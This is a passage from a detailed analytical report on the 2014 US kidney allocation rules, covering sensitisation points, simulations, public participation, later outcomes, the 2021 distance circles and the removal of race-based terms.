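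| CPRA of 95 per cent | 10.82 |
| CPRA of 98 per cent | 24.40 |
| CPRA of 99 per cent | 50.09 |
| CPRA of 100 per cent | 202.10 |

Waiting time now included any years on dialysis before a hospital listed the patient. In the earlier example of two women who started dialysis on the same day, this change cut the first woman's lead from three years to one, because the second woman received credit for her two years of dialysis before listing. The first woman kept the year she had gained by joining the list before dialysis. The committee refused to backdate waiting time to the day a patient's kidney function first fell low enough to qualify, because it had no reliable records of that date. It also rejected requests to limit the credit for earlier dialysis, because a limit would have disproportionately harmed minority candidates.

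The old formula gave 4 points to candidates above a sensitisation threshold, which was too much for some and too little for others. In 2010, candidates with a CPRA of 80 to 84 per cent received transplants at more than twice the rate of unsensitised candidates. Candidates with a CPRA of 100 per cent made up about 5 per cent of the list but less than 1 per cent of recipients. They received 0.09 compatible offers each per year, compared with about 17 for unsensitised candidates. The new scale reduced the points for a CPRA of 80 to 84 per cent to 2.46 and raised those for a CPRA of 100 per cent to 202.10.

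The committee derived these points from how often patients received offers. At the top of the scale, the points are close to the ratio between an unsensitised patient's offer rate and the candidate's own. At a CPRA of 98 per cent, for example, offers were 23 times rarer, and the candidate received 24.4 points. The committee could measure the size of the disadvantage from the offer data, but not how many years of waiting should compensate for it. A scale with half as many points at every level would have reflected the same data equally well.

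### Where categories override the points

Even 202 points could only move a candidate to the top of a local list, which was little use if no local donor was compatible. The rules therefore also gave some of these patients priority over a larger area. Candidates with a CPRA of 100 per cent had priority across the country, those at 99 per cent within their region, and those at 98 per cent in their local area. Within those areas, these groups came before all other candidates who needed only a kidney.

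The order of the later categories depended on the KDPI. For the best 20 per cent of kidneys, fully matched candidates in the top EPTS group came next, followed by past living donors, children, local adults in the top EPTS group, and then other local adults. For kidneys with a KDPI between 21 and 85 per cent, EPTS was not used, and children had no separate category above 34 per cent. For kidneys above 85 per cent, the rules combined local and regional adults in one category and ranked them by waiting time alone.

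Suppose four local adults are compatible with a kidney, and none of them has points for HLA-DR matching:

- Ines, aged 30, has been on dialysis for two years and is in the top EPTS group. She has 2 points.
- Walter, aged 60, has been on dialysis for eight years and has 8 points.
- Ruth, aged 58, once donated a kidney and has waited for six months. She has 4.5 points.
- Omar, aged 55, has a CPRA of 99 per cent and has waited for a year. He has 51.09 points.

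| KDPI of the kidney | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Omar | Ruth | Ines | Walter |
| 50% | Omar | Ruth | Walter | Ines |
| 90% | Omar | Walter | Ines | Ruth |

Walter has four times as many points as Ines but ranks behind her for the best kidney. Waiting another 20 years would not change that, because she is in a higher category. For the kidney with a KDPI of 50 per cent, they are in the same category and his longer wait puts him ahead.

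Ruth ranks ahead of Walter for the first two kidneys because past donors have their own priority category. Her 4 points for donating make no difference within that category, since every past donor in it has them. The points matter more when a kidney comes from outside her local area, because the category applies only locally. Her past donation gives her no advantage for the kidney with a KDPI of 90 per cent.

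Geography could also override expected survival. If Ines were on the list in another part of the region, Walter would rank ahead of her even for the best kidney, because all local adults came before regional ones. The number of points a criterion carried is therefore a poor guide to its importance in these rules. EPTS carried no points, but for the best kidneys it could outweigh any number of years of waiting, and it had no effect on who received other kidneys.

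### What the projected life years measured

The OPTN projected that each year's transplants would yield 15,223 more years of life under the 2011 plan and 8,380 more under the 2012 proposal. The second figure comes from simulations, which predicted that the typical recipient would live 12.73 years after a transplant under the proposal, up from 11.82 under the existing rules. Multiplying these lifespans by the number of recipients in each simulation gives totals of 144,676 and 136,296 years, a difference of 8,380.

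These totals include all the years recipients would live after the operation, even those they would have lived anyway on dialysis. As with the 2008 formula, much of the increase came from giving kidneys to people who would also live longer without a transplant. In the same simulations, the typical benefit of a transplant, compared with staying on the list, rose only from 5.01 to 5.27 years. Multiplied by the number of recipients, this increase comes to roughly 2,100 years, or a quarter of the published figure.

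The 2012 proposal seemed to gain more years than the 2008 formula, which relied much more heavily on expected benefit, because the two gains were measured differently. The 3,402 years projected in 2008 were a gain in LYFT, which subtracts survival on dialysis. Measured in LYFT, the projected gain from the 2012 proposal was only about 2,100 years.

Sources differ on what the 15,223 years measured. The Hospitalist describes them as years lived with a transplanted kidney, which suggests that they exclude years after the kidney fails. But the OPTN's slides for its board list this figure and the 8,380 together as gains in life years, so the two figures probably measure the same thing. If so, dropping the age band reduced the projected gain from each year's transplants by about 6,800 life years, or 45 per cent. Dropping it also raised the share of kidneys for people over 50 from 46 to 52 per cent.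 Age matching alone would have gained 14,044 years, so longevity matching added little to the 2011 plan's gain.

After the board's decision, Israni and colleagues published a projection that the new rules would add 9,130 life years, which the OPTN's *The New Kidney Allocation System (KAS) Frequently Asked Questions* rounds to "over 9,000". This figure was larger than the earlier one because they assumed 11,000 transplants under both the old and the new rules, while the earlier calculation had included a small fall in transplants under the new ones. The predicted lifespan after a transplant was slightly shorter than in the 2012 simulation, at 12.65 years. Israni and colleagues also projected that the transplanted kidneys would work for 2,750 more years in total.

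All these figures depended on hospitals accepting and refusing kidneys as they had in 2010, although the new rules would change which kidneys they were offered and for whom. One of the committee's main reasons for longevity matching was that fewer young recipients would outlive their first kidney and return to the list, which would leave more kidneys for other patients later. The simulator covered only one year of transplants, so it could not estimate how many.

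## How the 2014 rules were made, and what that process is said to show

These simulations were part of an eleven-year redesign. After the OPTN's board ordered the review in 2003, a subcommittee held public hearings on the faults of the existing system. In 2005 the subcommittee merged with the kidney committee, which began to write a new policy.

Most members of the committee were doctors. An attendance list in OPTN/UNOS's *Interim Report to the Board of Directors* (2013) names 26 members, 20 of whom had medical degrees. The others included two nurses, a social worker and a specialist in tissue matching. According to UNOS (2013), more than 250 people worked on the redesign, including officials and staff.

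### The forums and the written comments

In February 2007, hundreds of people met for a day at an airport hotel in Dallas to discuss the plan to rank patients by LYFT. They included surgeons, nurses, social workers, transplant recipients and living donors. David Robinson, who later wrote a book about the redesign, described the meeting at a panel discussion. The transcript, Hendrix's *Voices in the Code* (2023), has the same title as the book.

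Analysts showed the audience charts of who would gain and lose under the plan. The share of kidneys going to people in their twenties would rise from 7 to 23 per cent, while the share for people in their fifties would fall by about half. The lunchtime speaker was Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition that destroys the kidneys slowly. He ran marathons, had looked after his health for decades and was only now approaching dialysis. He would have had a much better chance of a transplant under the plan if his kidneys had failed when he was young. He told the meeting that the plan would punish him for having stayed well.

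At a second forum, in Saint Louis in January 2009, participants discussed the formula that the OPTN had published the previous September. The OPTN lists four professional societies and three kidney patient groups as having sent representatives. Further rounds of comment followed the 2011 plan and the 2012 proposal.

Outside comment clearly changed the formula twice. The committee added years on dialysis to the score after patients objected in 2007 to a ranking based on LYFT alone. It also replaced LYFT with EPTS after forum participants and transplant hospitals asked for something simpler and more predictable.

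The last round of comments had much less effect. The OPTN received 225 responses through its website between September and December 2012, of which 121 supported the proposal, 96 opposed it and 8 were neutral. Among the opponents, 43 worried about older candidates and 29 mentioned polycystic kidney disease. Patients with this disease usually reach kidney failure in their fifties, when few candidates qualify for the top EPTS group, but they tend to have fewer other illnesses than most patients their age. Several people asked the committee to include the diagnosis in EPTS, but it refused. It pointed out that people over 50 made up 63 per cent of the waiting list and would still receive 52 per cent of transplants, which it considered a fair compromise.

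The committee also left the points for sensitisation and the new definition of waiting time unchanged, but it did change some smaller rules. For example, hospitals would no longer have to ask every patient for the highest KDPI they would accept, and would need a patient's specific consent only for kidneys with a KDPI above 85 per cent.

The committee based some of its refusals on evidence. The proposal gave patients with blood group B priority for certain kidneys from group A donors, and one of the OPTN's regions wanted group O patients to have it too. A UNOS statistician presented data from one procurement organisation showing that antibody levels stayed low enough for such a transplant in 75 per cent of group B patients but only 31 per cent of group O patients. The priority was also meant to help minority patients, and a larger share of group B candidates were black. The committee kept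 the priority for group B alone.

### How the simulator worked

The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR) ran the simulations with a program that applies a set of rules to a list of candidates and a series of donated organs. SRTR's *Simulated Allocation Models* explains that chance partly determines whether a hospital accepts each offer and how long each patient lives, with or without a transplant. Analysts therefore run the program several times with the same rules, organs and candidates, and average the results.

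The committee reviewed more than 50 simulations between 2004 and 2012. For the final proposal, SRTR added the changes in stages and ran each version ten times, with 122,669 candidates.

| Rules | Transplants | Typical lifespan after transplant (years) | Typical gain over staying on the list (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | 11,531 | 11.82 | 5.01 |
| Adding credit for earlier dialysis, priority for group B and other changes | 11,595 | 11.72 | 4.95 |
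| Also adding longevity matching, the sensitisation scale and national priority from a CPRA of 98% | 11,386 | 12.63 | 5.24 |
| The same, but with national priority only at a CPRA of 100% | 11,365 | 12.73 | 5.27 |

The committee learned from the stages that crediting earlier dialysis, which it wanted to do for fairness, would reduce survival very little. It could not tell from them how much of the later gain came from longevity matching, because SRTR added several other changes at the same time. The committee chose the last version, under which fewer kidneys would travel between areas than under the third.

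The ten runs under the existing rules gave lifespans between 11.75 and 11.85 years. This narrow range reflects only random variation between runs, since an incorrect assumption about hospitals would have affected all ten in the same way.

The predicted effect of the new rules on patients with polycystic kidney disease depends on the baseline. In 2010, 830 of these patients received transplants, but the simulator put the number at 910 under the same rules. It predicted 830 under the new rules, which matches the real figure but is 80 transplants, or 9 per cent, below the simulated one. Comparing the two simulated figures is fairer, because whatever made the simulator overestimate the number under the old rules probably affected its prediction for the new ones too.

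### What the simulator could not predict

Hospitals may become more or less selective when a new formula changes their offers. Under the existing rules, candidates with a CPRA of 80 to 84 per cent received transplants more often than unsensitised candidates, despite getting only about a third as many compatible offers. The committee attributed this to differences in which offers hospitals accepted. A simulator that relied on past acceptance decisions could not predict whether hospitals would keep making similar decisions once the points changed.

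Gustafson, Israni and colleagues later compared the forecasts with what happened. The simulator had correctly predicted the direction of most changes in who received kidneys, but not their size. The share of transplants going to candidates with a CPRA of 100 per cent rose by about 9 percentage points instead of the predicted 2. Sharing of kidneys between areas was also predicted to rise by 2 points but rose by nearly 10, while patients with blood group B gained much less than expected. Gustafson and colleagues thought the errors probably came from the simulator's reliance on old data and its inability to predict changes in how hospitals listed patients and accepted organs.

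The committee could reject a design that harmed a group it wanted to help by knowing only the direction of the design's effect, but it also needed to know the size of the effect to set an exchange rate between criteria. Someone might accept a bonus worth 202 years of waiting if it moved 2 per cent of transplants, but not if it moved 9 per cent.

### Robinson's four practices

Robinson, in *Voices in the Code* (2022), treats the redesign as a rare example of people building life-and-death software in a relatively inclusive and accountable way. Robinson trained as a lawyer and co-founded Upturn, an organisation that works with civil rights groups on technology. He thinks the case has lessons for the software that courts, welfare offices and employers use to make decisions about people.

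David G. Robinson describes four practices that experts recommend for software like the kidney formula in the Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*: participation, transparency, forecasting and auditing. He credits participation with defeating the plan to maximise life years, which people at the public meetings said was unfair. He also found that participants in the meetings gradually changed one another's minds about what would be fair.

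Robinson uses "transparency" to mean more than publishing code or data. People could discuss the kidney formula because experts had written plain summaries and drawn clear charts. Forecasting let patients see how a proposal would affect people like them without doing their own analysis. On auditing, he stresses that SRTR, which checks the results, is separate from UNOS, which runs the matching system. He points to post-2014 data showing transplant rates for different racial groups moving closer together.

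Robinson also criticises the process because the debate concentrated on what the formula could adjust, mainly the balance between equal chances and total benefit, and neglected large differences between areas. The OPTN's board knew about those differences. A resolution in UNOS's *Policy Oversight* calls them "unacceptably high" and requires each organ's committee to define a measure of fairness by June 2013. The kidney proposal still offered most kidneys locally first. In 2017 a woman who needed a lung sued over the same kind of geographic boundary, and officials began changing the lung rules within days. Robinson thinks the boundaries should have been removed, but doubts that a rushed court case is generally a good way to make such decisions.

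His other worry is that numbers can act as a "moral anesthetic". Saying that one patient had more points than another hides that people chose to let the second go without a kidney. He thinks this can also be useful, because someone has to make the choice and nobody can face all the suffering involved. Deborah Raji, a computer science researcher on the panel, was more critical, saying that institutions use algorithms to avoid responsibility. Another panellist, the Cornell professor Nathan Matias, described what happens without a formula. In a study of online fundraising campaigns during the Covid pandemic, more than 40 per cent raised nothing, while the top 1 per cent received a quarter of the money.

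### Whether participation decided the outcome

Robinson argues that participation mattered mainly by comparing the first plan with the final rules. The experts wanted to maximise benefit but got something very different, and he reports that many are still angry. He made this argument after mentioning an email in which, he says, the head of UNOS compared public participation to putting a toddler's drawing on the wall.

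The experts who favoured LYFT lost, but the comparison does not show that patients defeated them. The surgeons' society also opposed the 2008 formula, and the OPTN's explanation for dropping LYFT emphasises its complexity and the practical problems it would have caused hospitals. Government officials, not patients, stopped the age band. In 2012, when the committee had settled on a design that most regions supported, objections from older patients and patients with polycystic kidney disease did not change the formula. Patients seem to have had the most influence early on, when surgeons and hospitals also wanted changes.

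Robinson's sources may also have affected his account. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) reports that his research had by then included interviews with ten experts, among them a surgeon who had chaired the committee. When Matias suggested that the people who organised the discussions deserved much of the credit, Robinson agreed but said the historical record contained little about their work.

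Experts also largely set the agenda. The committee and its analysts prepared most of the options that others discussed, although participants in Saint Louis persuaded them to consider age matching. Matias warned that whoever defines terms such as "equity" and "utility" can steer a debate and silence some participants. The OPTN's ethics committee endorsed the 2012 proposal but wanted an explicit discussion of how its parts related to justice and utility, according to OPTN/UNOS's *Ethics Committee* (2013).

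Robinson accepts that central analysis gives power to the analysts. He replies that without it, people who couldn't afford their own analysis could not take part, and that open data let outsiders find mistakes, as some academics did. This is a good answer about errors in a forecast, but it is less convincing about designs that nobody simulated, because a patient can question a chart much more easily than produce a rival one.

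### The patients who were missing

Robinson calls the outreach haphazard. Grawe heard about the Dallas meeting through a patients' group, and another activist heard about the process from his kidney doctor, who was on the committee. Taking part could mean flying to a hotel in another city. People no doctor had referred for a transplant were unlikely to hear about the meetings, and the formula could not help them unless a hospital listed them. Hospitals have a reason to avoid risky patients, because regulators can close a transplant programme with poor results. Robinson heard one surgeon say, "I can't afford to be a 95% surgeon in a 97% world".

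The committee gave these patients some consideration. The OPTN's minority affairs committee strongly supported the credit for dialysis before listing, which helped people referred late. Eight commenters and two regions objected to it. Some members of the kidney committee thought that patients who had sought a transplant early should not lose their place to people who had not. Others replied that patients could have many good reasons for delay. The credit stayed in the policy, so other people successfully defended the interests of some absent patients.

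Simply inviting more patients might not solve the problem. Raji warned that designers can treat one patient as representative of all, and that adding more perspectives can cause serious delays. She suggested also helping outside auditors and affected people challenge a system once it is in use. Patients can describe how a formula harms them even if they don't know which variables belong in it.

Robinson added that people with disabilities had organised themselves and helped to shape the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 without waiting to be invited. He also warned supporters of participation that they may dislike its results. In surveys, the public tends to favour giving former alcoholics lower priority for livers, even if those patients would do better after a transplant.

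### Ten years of work and an unusual setting

The long process harmed patients. In 2012 a *Chicago Tribune* editorial, which the committee later showed to the OPTN's board, complained that people were dying while officials delayed. If the final rules gained roughly 2,100 years of life annually compared with staying on the list, as the simulations implied, each year of delay lost about that many. Some of the delay produced better rules, so not all of this loss was avoidable.

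Robinson argues that the work is reasonable when spread over many decisions. UNOS estimated that implementing the new rules would take about 10,500 hours. If they governed 11,000 transplants a year for a decade, that would be about six minutes per transplant, though the figure leaves out the years of meetings and analysis. DemocracySpot's favourable review, *Voices in the Code* (2022), likewise presents the case as an argument for making such decisions nationally. But the work per decision would be much greater for a system that makes few decisions or needs revising every year.

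Kidney allocation also had advantages that many systems lack. Federal rules required the OPTN to develop its policies with advice from its members and other interested parties. There were national records of transplants and a separate, publicly funded body to analyse them. Surgeons already met at annual conferences, and patients had their own organisations. By contrast, Raji pointed out that people refused a job or a flat may not even know an algorithm was involved.

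Robinson was teaching a law seminar about automated decisions, most of which had gone wrong, when two of his students looked for one that had gone relatively well and found the kidney case. Because the case was chosen for its relative success, it can show that such a process is possible, but not how often it would work elsewhere. Robinson acknowledges that the process depended on people with the time and money to explain the choices, and argues that anyone who wants real participation in an important decision should expect to pay for that work.

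## What the 2014 rules did and how they were corrected

The new rules changed who received kidneys almost as soon as they took effect on 4 December 2014. *KAS Turns Four* (Stewart, Wilk and Klassen, 2019) tracks deceased-donor transplants month by month from a year before the change until September 2018. All three authors worked for UNOS, so the evaluation was not independent, but they used complete national records and reported a failure as well as successes.

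| Share of all transplants from deceased donors | Before | Soon after | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient had a CPRA of 99 or 100% | 2% | 17% | 9% |
| Recipient had spent ten or more years on dialysis | 4% | over 15% | 5% |
| Recipient was Black | 32% | nearly 40% | 34% |
| Recipient was 65 or over | 23% | 18% | nearly 23% |
| Recipient was 65 or over and the kidney's KDPI was below 35% | 6% | 3% | 3% |
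| Kidney left the donor's local area | 20% | 33% | 30% |

Other things were changing at the same time, so the rules did not necessarily cause every difference between before and after. The evidence that they did is strongest for the last row. Among recipients with a CPRA of 98 per cent or less, the share of kidneys from outside the local area did not change when the rules did, so almost all of the initial increase must have come from the new regional and national priority for the most sensitised candidates.

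The formula probably had little to do with the growth in transplants, from about 900 a month in 2014 to nearly 1,150 in September 2018. The growth began before the new rules, and the supply of donors was expanding. The number of donors who had died of drug overdoses tripled between 2010 and 2017. The number declared dead because their circulation had stopped, rather than because of brain death, rose by 70 per cent between 2012 and 2017.

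### The surge and its fading

The most sensitised candidates, those with a CPRA of 99 or 100 per cent, made up about 7 per cent of the waiting list. Many had waited for years under rules that gave them little help. The new rules moved all of them to the front at once, so they received 17 per cent of kidneys at first. Their share fell to about 9 per cent as they received transplants and left the list.

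The same thing happened with patients who had been on dialysis for a long time. The new definition of waiting time gave some of them ten or more years of credit on a single day, and they received transplants soon afterward. Anyone who judged the rules by their first six months would have greatly overestimated how many kidneys would go to these priority groups in the long run.

The simulator's forecast of a 2-point rise for candidates with a CPRA of 100 per cent still underestimated the lasting effect. In 2018, after the surge, the share for the slightly larger group at 99 or 100 per cent was about 7 points higher than before the change. The share then fell further. Lentine and colleagues, who count everyone at 98 per cent or above, report a share of 12.5 per cent in 2015, 6.1 per cent in 2022 and 7.1 per cent in 2024.

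Black patients' share of transplants also rose sharply, then settled at 34 per cent, slightly above their 32 per cent share of the waiting list. The credit for dialysis before listing explains most of the early rise, since Black patients had lost more waiting time to late referral. The priority for patients with blood group B helped far fewer people. Transplants of certain group A and AB kidneys into these patients increased from fewer than five a month to about 20.

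A proportionate share of kidneys from deceased donors is a limited measure of fairness, because it leaves out patients who were never listed and kidneys from living donors. In 2024 Black patients made up 30.5 per cent of the waiting list and received 36.4 per cent of kidneys from deceased donors, but only 13 per cent of those from living donors.

### Older patients and longevity matching

Older patients had feared that they would lose many transplants, and the simulations also projected this. The share of transplants going to those aged 65 and over fell by 5 percentage points but had nearly recovered by 2018. Lentine and colleagues found that in 2024 candidates in this age group received 24.6 transplants per 100 years of waiting, the highest rate of any adult age group for the first time since 2014. The rate was 24.1 for those aged 18 to 34 and 20.9, the lowest, for those aged 50 to 64.

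Despite this recovery, the formula may have reduced older patients' access to the best kidneys while other changes brought them more kidneys of lower quality. Older patients are more willing than younger ones to accept kidneys with a KDPI above 85 per cent, and the supply of such kidneys grew.

Longevity matching achieved its immediate aim. Transplants of kidneys with a KDPI below 35 per cent into people aged 65 or over fell from 6 to 3 per cent of the total and stayed there. Unlike the surge in transplants for sensitised patients, this change did not depend on a backlog.

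It is much harder to tell whether the new rules produced the projected gain in years of life. If the predicted lifespan of 12.65 years is right, half of those who received kidneys in the first weeks should live until at least mid-2027, so nobody can yet observe the typical lifespan directly. The early results were slightly worse, if anything. The share of transplanted kidneys still working after a year fell from 94.1 to 93.6 per cent, which could be chance. The share of recipients who needed dialysis in the week after surgery rose from about 25 to over 30 per cent before falling again. Stewart and colleagues suggest that the early surge of sensitised patients and those who had spent years on dialysis caused some of this.

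Critics also point to mismatches that the four-factor EPTS score allows. Giorgakis and colleagues compare two candidates who both have an EPTS score of 36 per cent. One is 27 and has type 1 diabetes, two failed transplants and eight years of dialysis. The other is 64 and has never had a transplant or started dialysis. The OPTN's formula gives each of them a raw score of about 1.96. Neither qualifies for the top group, so they compete on points, and the 64-year-old ranks first if the 27-year-old has waited less time. Giorgakis and colleagues think this is a flaw because the younger patient has more years to gain, which EPTS does not measure.

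### From service areas to circles

The 2014 rules did not change the boundaries of the 58 local areas, each the territory of one procurement organisation. In the first half of 2018, candidates in the fastest area received transplants at 17 times the rate of those in the slowest, a gap too large for chance to explain. *Elimination of DSA and Region from Kidney Allocation Policy* (Castro, 2019), a briefing for the OPTN's board, reported that typical waits ranged from 1.28 years in some places to 10.52 in parts of California, after adjusting for differences between patients. Candidates received one point per year of waiting, so the difference in waits was worth more than twice the bonus for having donated a kidney.

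In November 2017 the head of HRSA told the OPTN that its use of these areas "has not and cannot be justified" under the Final Rule, which restricts the role of geography. The areas' boundaries marked where each organisation had to recover organs, and nobody had designed them to distribute organs fairly.

The moral argument predated the rule. In the 1980s, a federal task force called donated organs a national resource and said that "accidents of geography" should not decide who received them. Castro also cites a 2012 survey in which 81.7 per cent of respondents wanted their organs to go to more urgent patients, wherever those patients lived. The survey is weaker support for changing the kidney rules, because they hardly consider urgency.

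Keeping kidneys near the donor has practical advantages, because a kidney deteriorates in cold storage and long journeys cost money and can go wrong. In August 2019 the kidney committee proposed replacing the local areas with a circle around each donor's hospital, with a radius of 500 nautical miles. Many people objected that transport would delay transplants and waste kidneys. The committee accepted that it might have given too much weight to broad distribution, and reduced the radius to 250 nautical miles (about 460 kilometres), which cut the circle's area by three-quarters.

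Candidates inside the circle now rank ahead of similar candidates outside it. They also receive up to two points for being close to the donor, each equal to a year of waiting. Suppose one candidate has waited six years and is listed next door to the donor's hospital, while another has waited seven and a half and is listed near the edge of the circle. If the first earns two points for proximity and the second earns almost none, the first ranks higher. Candidates outside the circle can earn up to four proximity points, but they still rank below everyone in the same group inside it. Candidates at hospitals on either side of the line can therefore still have very different chances of getting the same kidney, although the line now moves with each donor.

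The circles took effect on 15 March 2021. According to *Impact of Cold Ischemia Time on Allograft Survival and Policy*, the share of kidneys that stayed local fell from 71 to 42 per cent, and the typical time in cold storage rose from 17 to 19.6 hours.

Candidates with a CPRA between 80 and 98 per cent benefited most clearly. Their share of transplants rose from 7.0 per cent in 2020 to 10.4 per cent in 2021. By 2024 they were receiving 33.7 transplants per 100 years of waiting, more than any other group, while candidates with a CPRA above zero but below 20 per cent received 18.6.

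This partly undid one aim of the 2014 rules, which was to reduce the advantage of candidates with a CPRA just above 80 per cent. The committee had calculated the new scale when most offers were local, and the points stayed the same when the geography changed. A candidate with several extra points now comes near the top for every compatible kidney in a much larger area, which probably explains the jump.

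### Why more kidneys went unused

One goal of the 2014 rules was to get more of the riskier kidneys transplanted, but they failed to do this. Hospitals still did not use about 60 per cent of kidneys with a KDPI above 85 per cent. The overall rate of nonuse stayed between 18 and 20 per cent from 2007 to 2017. In 2017 it was 18.9 per cent, or 3,534 kidneys.

Nonuse of deceased donor kidneys rose from an average of 21.2 per cent in the two years before the circles to 25.8 per cent between their introduction and January 2023, as Wood, VanDerwerken and colleagues (2024) report in *Diagnosing the Recent Decrease in Utilization of Deceased Donor Kidneys*. Lentine and colleagues put it at 29.3 per cent for the whole of 2024.

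The share of recovered kidneys that go unused has since fallen slightly. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) reports that surgeons transplanted 20,699 of the 28,746 kidneys recovered from adult donors between November 2024 and October 2025. The other 28.0 per cent went unused, compared with 30.3 per cent a year earlier.

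The timing led many people to blame the circles, and there is a plausible mechanism. A larger area contains more hospitals, so a kidney that nobody wants is refused more times. *Predicting offer burden to optimize batch sizes in simultaneously expiring kidney offers* reports that a quarter of transplanted kidneys had first been offered to at least 73 candidates, and that some hospitals receive 700 offers a month. Each refusal adds to the kidney's time in storage, which makes the next hospital more likely to refuse it. Procurement organisations responded by placing more kidneys outside the ranked order.

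But the donors were changing as well. Wood and colleagues estimated that surgeons would have transplanted 2,334 more kidneys by January 2023 if nonuse had stayed at its earlier rate. They linked 769 of these (33 per cent) to slower acceptance of offers under the circles, and 994 (43 per cent) to an increase in older donors, donors whose circulation had stopped, and donors with high creatinine. They linked another 542 to a gradual rise in nonuse that had begun before the circles and that they could not explain. The pandemic had no significant effect.

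On this estimate, the circles caused the loss of about 400 kidneys a year. The figure is uncertain because the circles began everywhere on the same day, leaving no part of the country for comparison. Some hospitals may also have taken longer to accept offers because the kidneys were worse in ways the records did not capture. Still, the analysis is good evidence that the circles did not cause most of the increase.

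Donors have changed even more since then. According to *The Evolving Kidney Donor Pool Shaping Outcomes in Graft Survival*, the share of donors with a KDPI above 85 per cent rose from 10.8 per cent in 2018 to 13.7 per cent in 2022 and 22.5 per cent in 2024. In 2024 hospitals left about 70 per cent of these kidneys unused and, by implication, about 18 per cent of the rest. At those rates, the growth in the riskiest group since 2018 would alone have raised overall nonuse by about 6 percentage points, more than half of the increase since 2017. This rough calculation suggests that the makeup of the donor pool affects nonuse more than the shape of the local area does.

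The rate of nonuse can also rise while outcomes for patients improve. Suppose surgeons transplant 80 of 100 recovered kidneys. If procurement organisations then recover another 20 much riskier kidneys and surgeons use six of them, six more people receive a transplant but nonuse rises from 20 to 28 per cent. The overall rate doesn't measure the loss that matters, which is the number of unused kidneys that would have helped someone if they had arrived sooner or gone to a different hospital.

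### Race in the estimate of a patient's kidney function

Race affected two of the measurements used in the allocation formula, although the formula never gave points for race. One was the estimate of a patient's kidney function, which determines when waiting time can begin for someone who has not started dialysis.

Laboratories estimate kidney function from the level of creatinine in the blood. In 1999 researchers revised a standard equation so that it gave a higher estimate for a Black patient than for anyone else with the same creatinine level, age and sex. They meant to make the estimates more accurate, because some studies had found that Black people had more creatinine at the same level of kidney function. Without the adjustment, the equation would therefore underestimate their kidney function. But *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026)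 reports that these studies included few Black patients and that the explanation for the difference was false.

The adjustment harmed patients because their estimate had to fall to 20 millilitres a minute before they could start accumulating waiting time. If the adjustment raises the estimate by 16 per cent, a Black patient whose unadjusted result is 20 gets a result of 23.2 and has to wait until the unadjusted result falls to 17.2. For a patient who loses 2 millilitres a minute each year, this takes about 1.4 years, which is worth 1.4 points.

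Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of removing the race term on 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease (*Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*). Without the term, the patients reached the threshold sooner. The common estimates also agreed poorly with direct measurements of kidney function. This weakens the argument that the term was needed for accuracy, but it also means that removing the term did not make the estimates precise.

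The OPTN banned race-based equations in July 2022. The ban protected future candidates but did not restore the waiting time that others had already lost, so in December the board unanimously approved a correction. Effective 5 January 2023, it required hospitals to search for old test results and backdate the waiting time of any Black candidate who would have qualified earlier without the race term. OPTN's original proposal, *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, had only encouraged hospitals to take part.

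Khazanchi and colleagues published the main evaluation in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. They examined records of 181,314 candidates, 31.1 per cent of them Black, and compared the trend in transplants before and after the correction began. HealthDay (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates gained a total of 51,061 years of waiting time. The median gain was 1.7 years, but the mean was 2.4, because some candidates gained much more.

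The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, and then declined slowly. According to ConsultantLive, the rate rose both for candidates who had started dialysis and for those who had not, while transplants from living donors did not change significantly. This difference supports the view that the correction caused the increase, because waiting time affects only who receives kidneys from deceased donors. By June 2025, 7,484 of the people who had received a correction had received a kidney.

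The rate for all other candidates did not change significantly. Ebony Boulware, a doctor who was not involved in the study, wrote that improving care for Black patients therefore did not seem to have harmed anyone else. The others' rate indeed did not fall, but each kidney can go to only one person. If the number of kidneys had been fixed, a gain of 5.3 per 1,000 for Black candidates would have meant a loss of about 2.4 per 1,000 for the others, who were more than twice as numerous. Because the supply was growing, the others could keep their existing rate while giving up some of the increase they might otherwise have had. The argument for the correction is that they had no fair claim to that advantage, which can be true even if they lost something.

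Many eligible patients may have missed out on a correction. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that fewer than one in three Black candidates received one, and researchers at CU Anschutz found that 32 per cent of listings were corrected in the first year. Some of the other candidates had never qualified, because nobody diagnosed their disease until their kidneys had failed. Others lacked the necessary laboratory records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that, of 274 patients eligible for review at one hospital, 109 received a correction and 104 did not have those records.

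The designers of the 2014 rules had refused to backdate waiting time in this way because records were missing. In 2023 the OPTN decided that an incomplete correction was better than none. Patients who had seen a doctor regularly were probably the most likely to have the records, so the correction may have done the least for those with the worst access to care.

### Race in the score for donated kidneys

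The original model for the second measurement, the KDPI, included a coefficient of 0.179 for Black donors, which multiplied the estimated risk that a kidney would fail by *e*^0.179, or about 1.20. The 55-year-old donor with high blood pressure in the earlier example had a relative risk of 1.45. If that donor was Black, the relative risk rose to 1.73, which raised the KDPI from roughly 56 to 73 per cent on the scale in use in 2024.

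The race term in the equation for kidney function made Black patients' kidneys seem healthier, while the one in the donor kidney calculation made Black donors' kidneys seem worse, which encouraged hospitals to refuse them. American Kidney Fund's *Finalized change to OPTN calculation for deceased donor kidneys is a win* notes that Black patients are more likely than others to receive kidneys from Black donors, so they probably suffered much of the harm from these refusals.

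The race term in the KDPI had a stronger argument behind it than the one in the equation. In the records that analysts used to fit the model, Black donors' kidneys failed sooner on average, even after adjusting for the other nine factors. Leaving out a factor that predicts failure usually makes a model less accurate. Patients deciding whether to accept a kidney also have an interest in knowing its risk, even if the reasons for it are unclear.

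The main objection is that an average for a racial group can be a poor estimate for its individual members. Part of the difference probably comes from variants of a gene called *APOL1*, which are common in people with recent West African ancestry and can damage the kidneys of those who inherit two copies. Most Black donors do not have two copies. If one Black donor in eight had kidneys with 2.6 times the usual risk of failure and the other seven had kidneys with the usual risk, the average risk would be 20 per cent higher, as in the KDPI. That estimate would be too high for seven of the donors and far too low for the eighth. Unlike a race term, a genetic test could distinguish between them.

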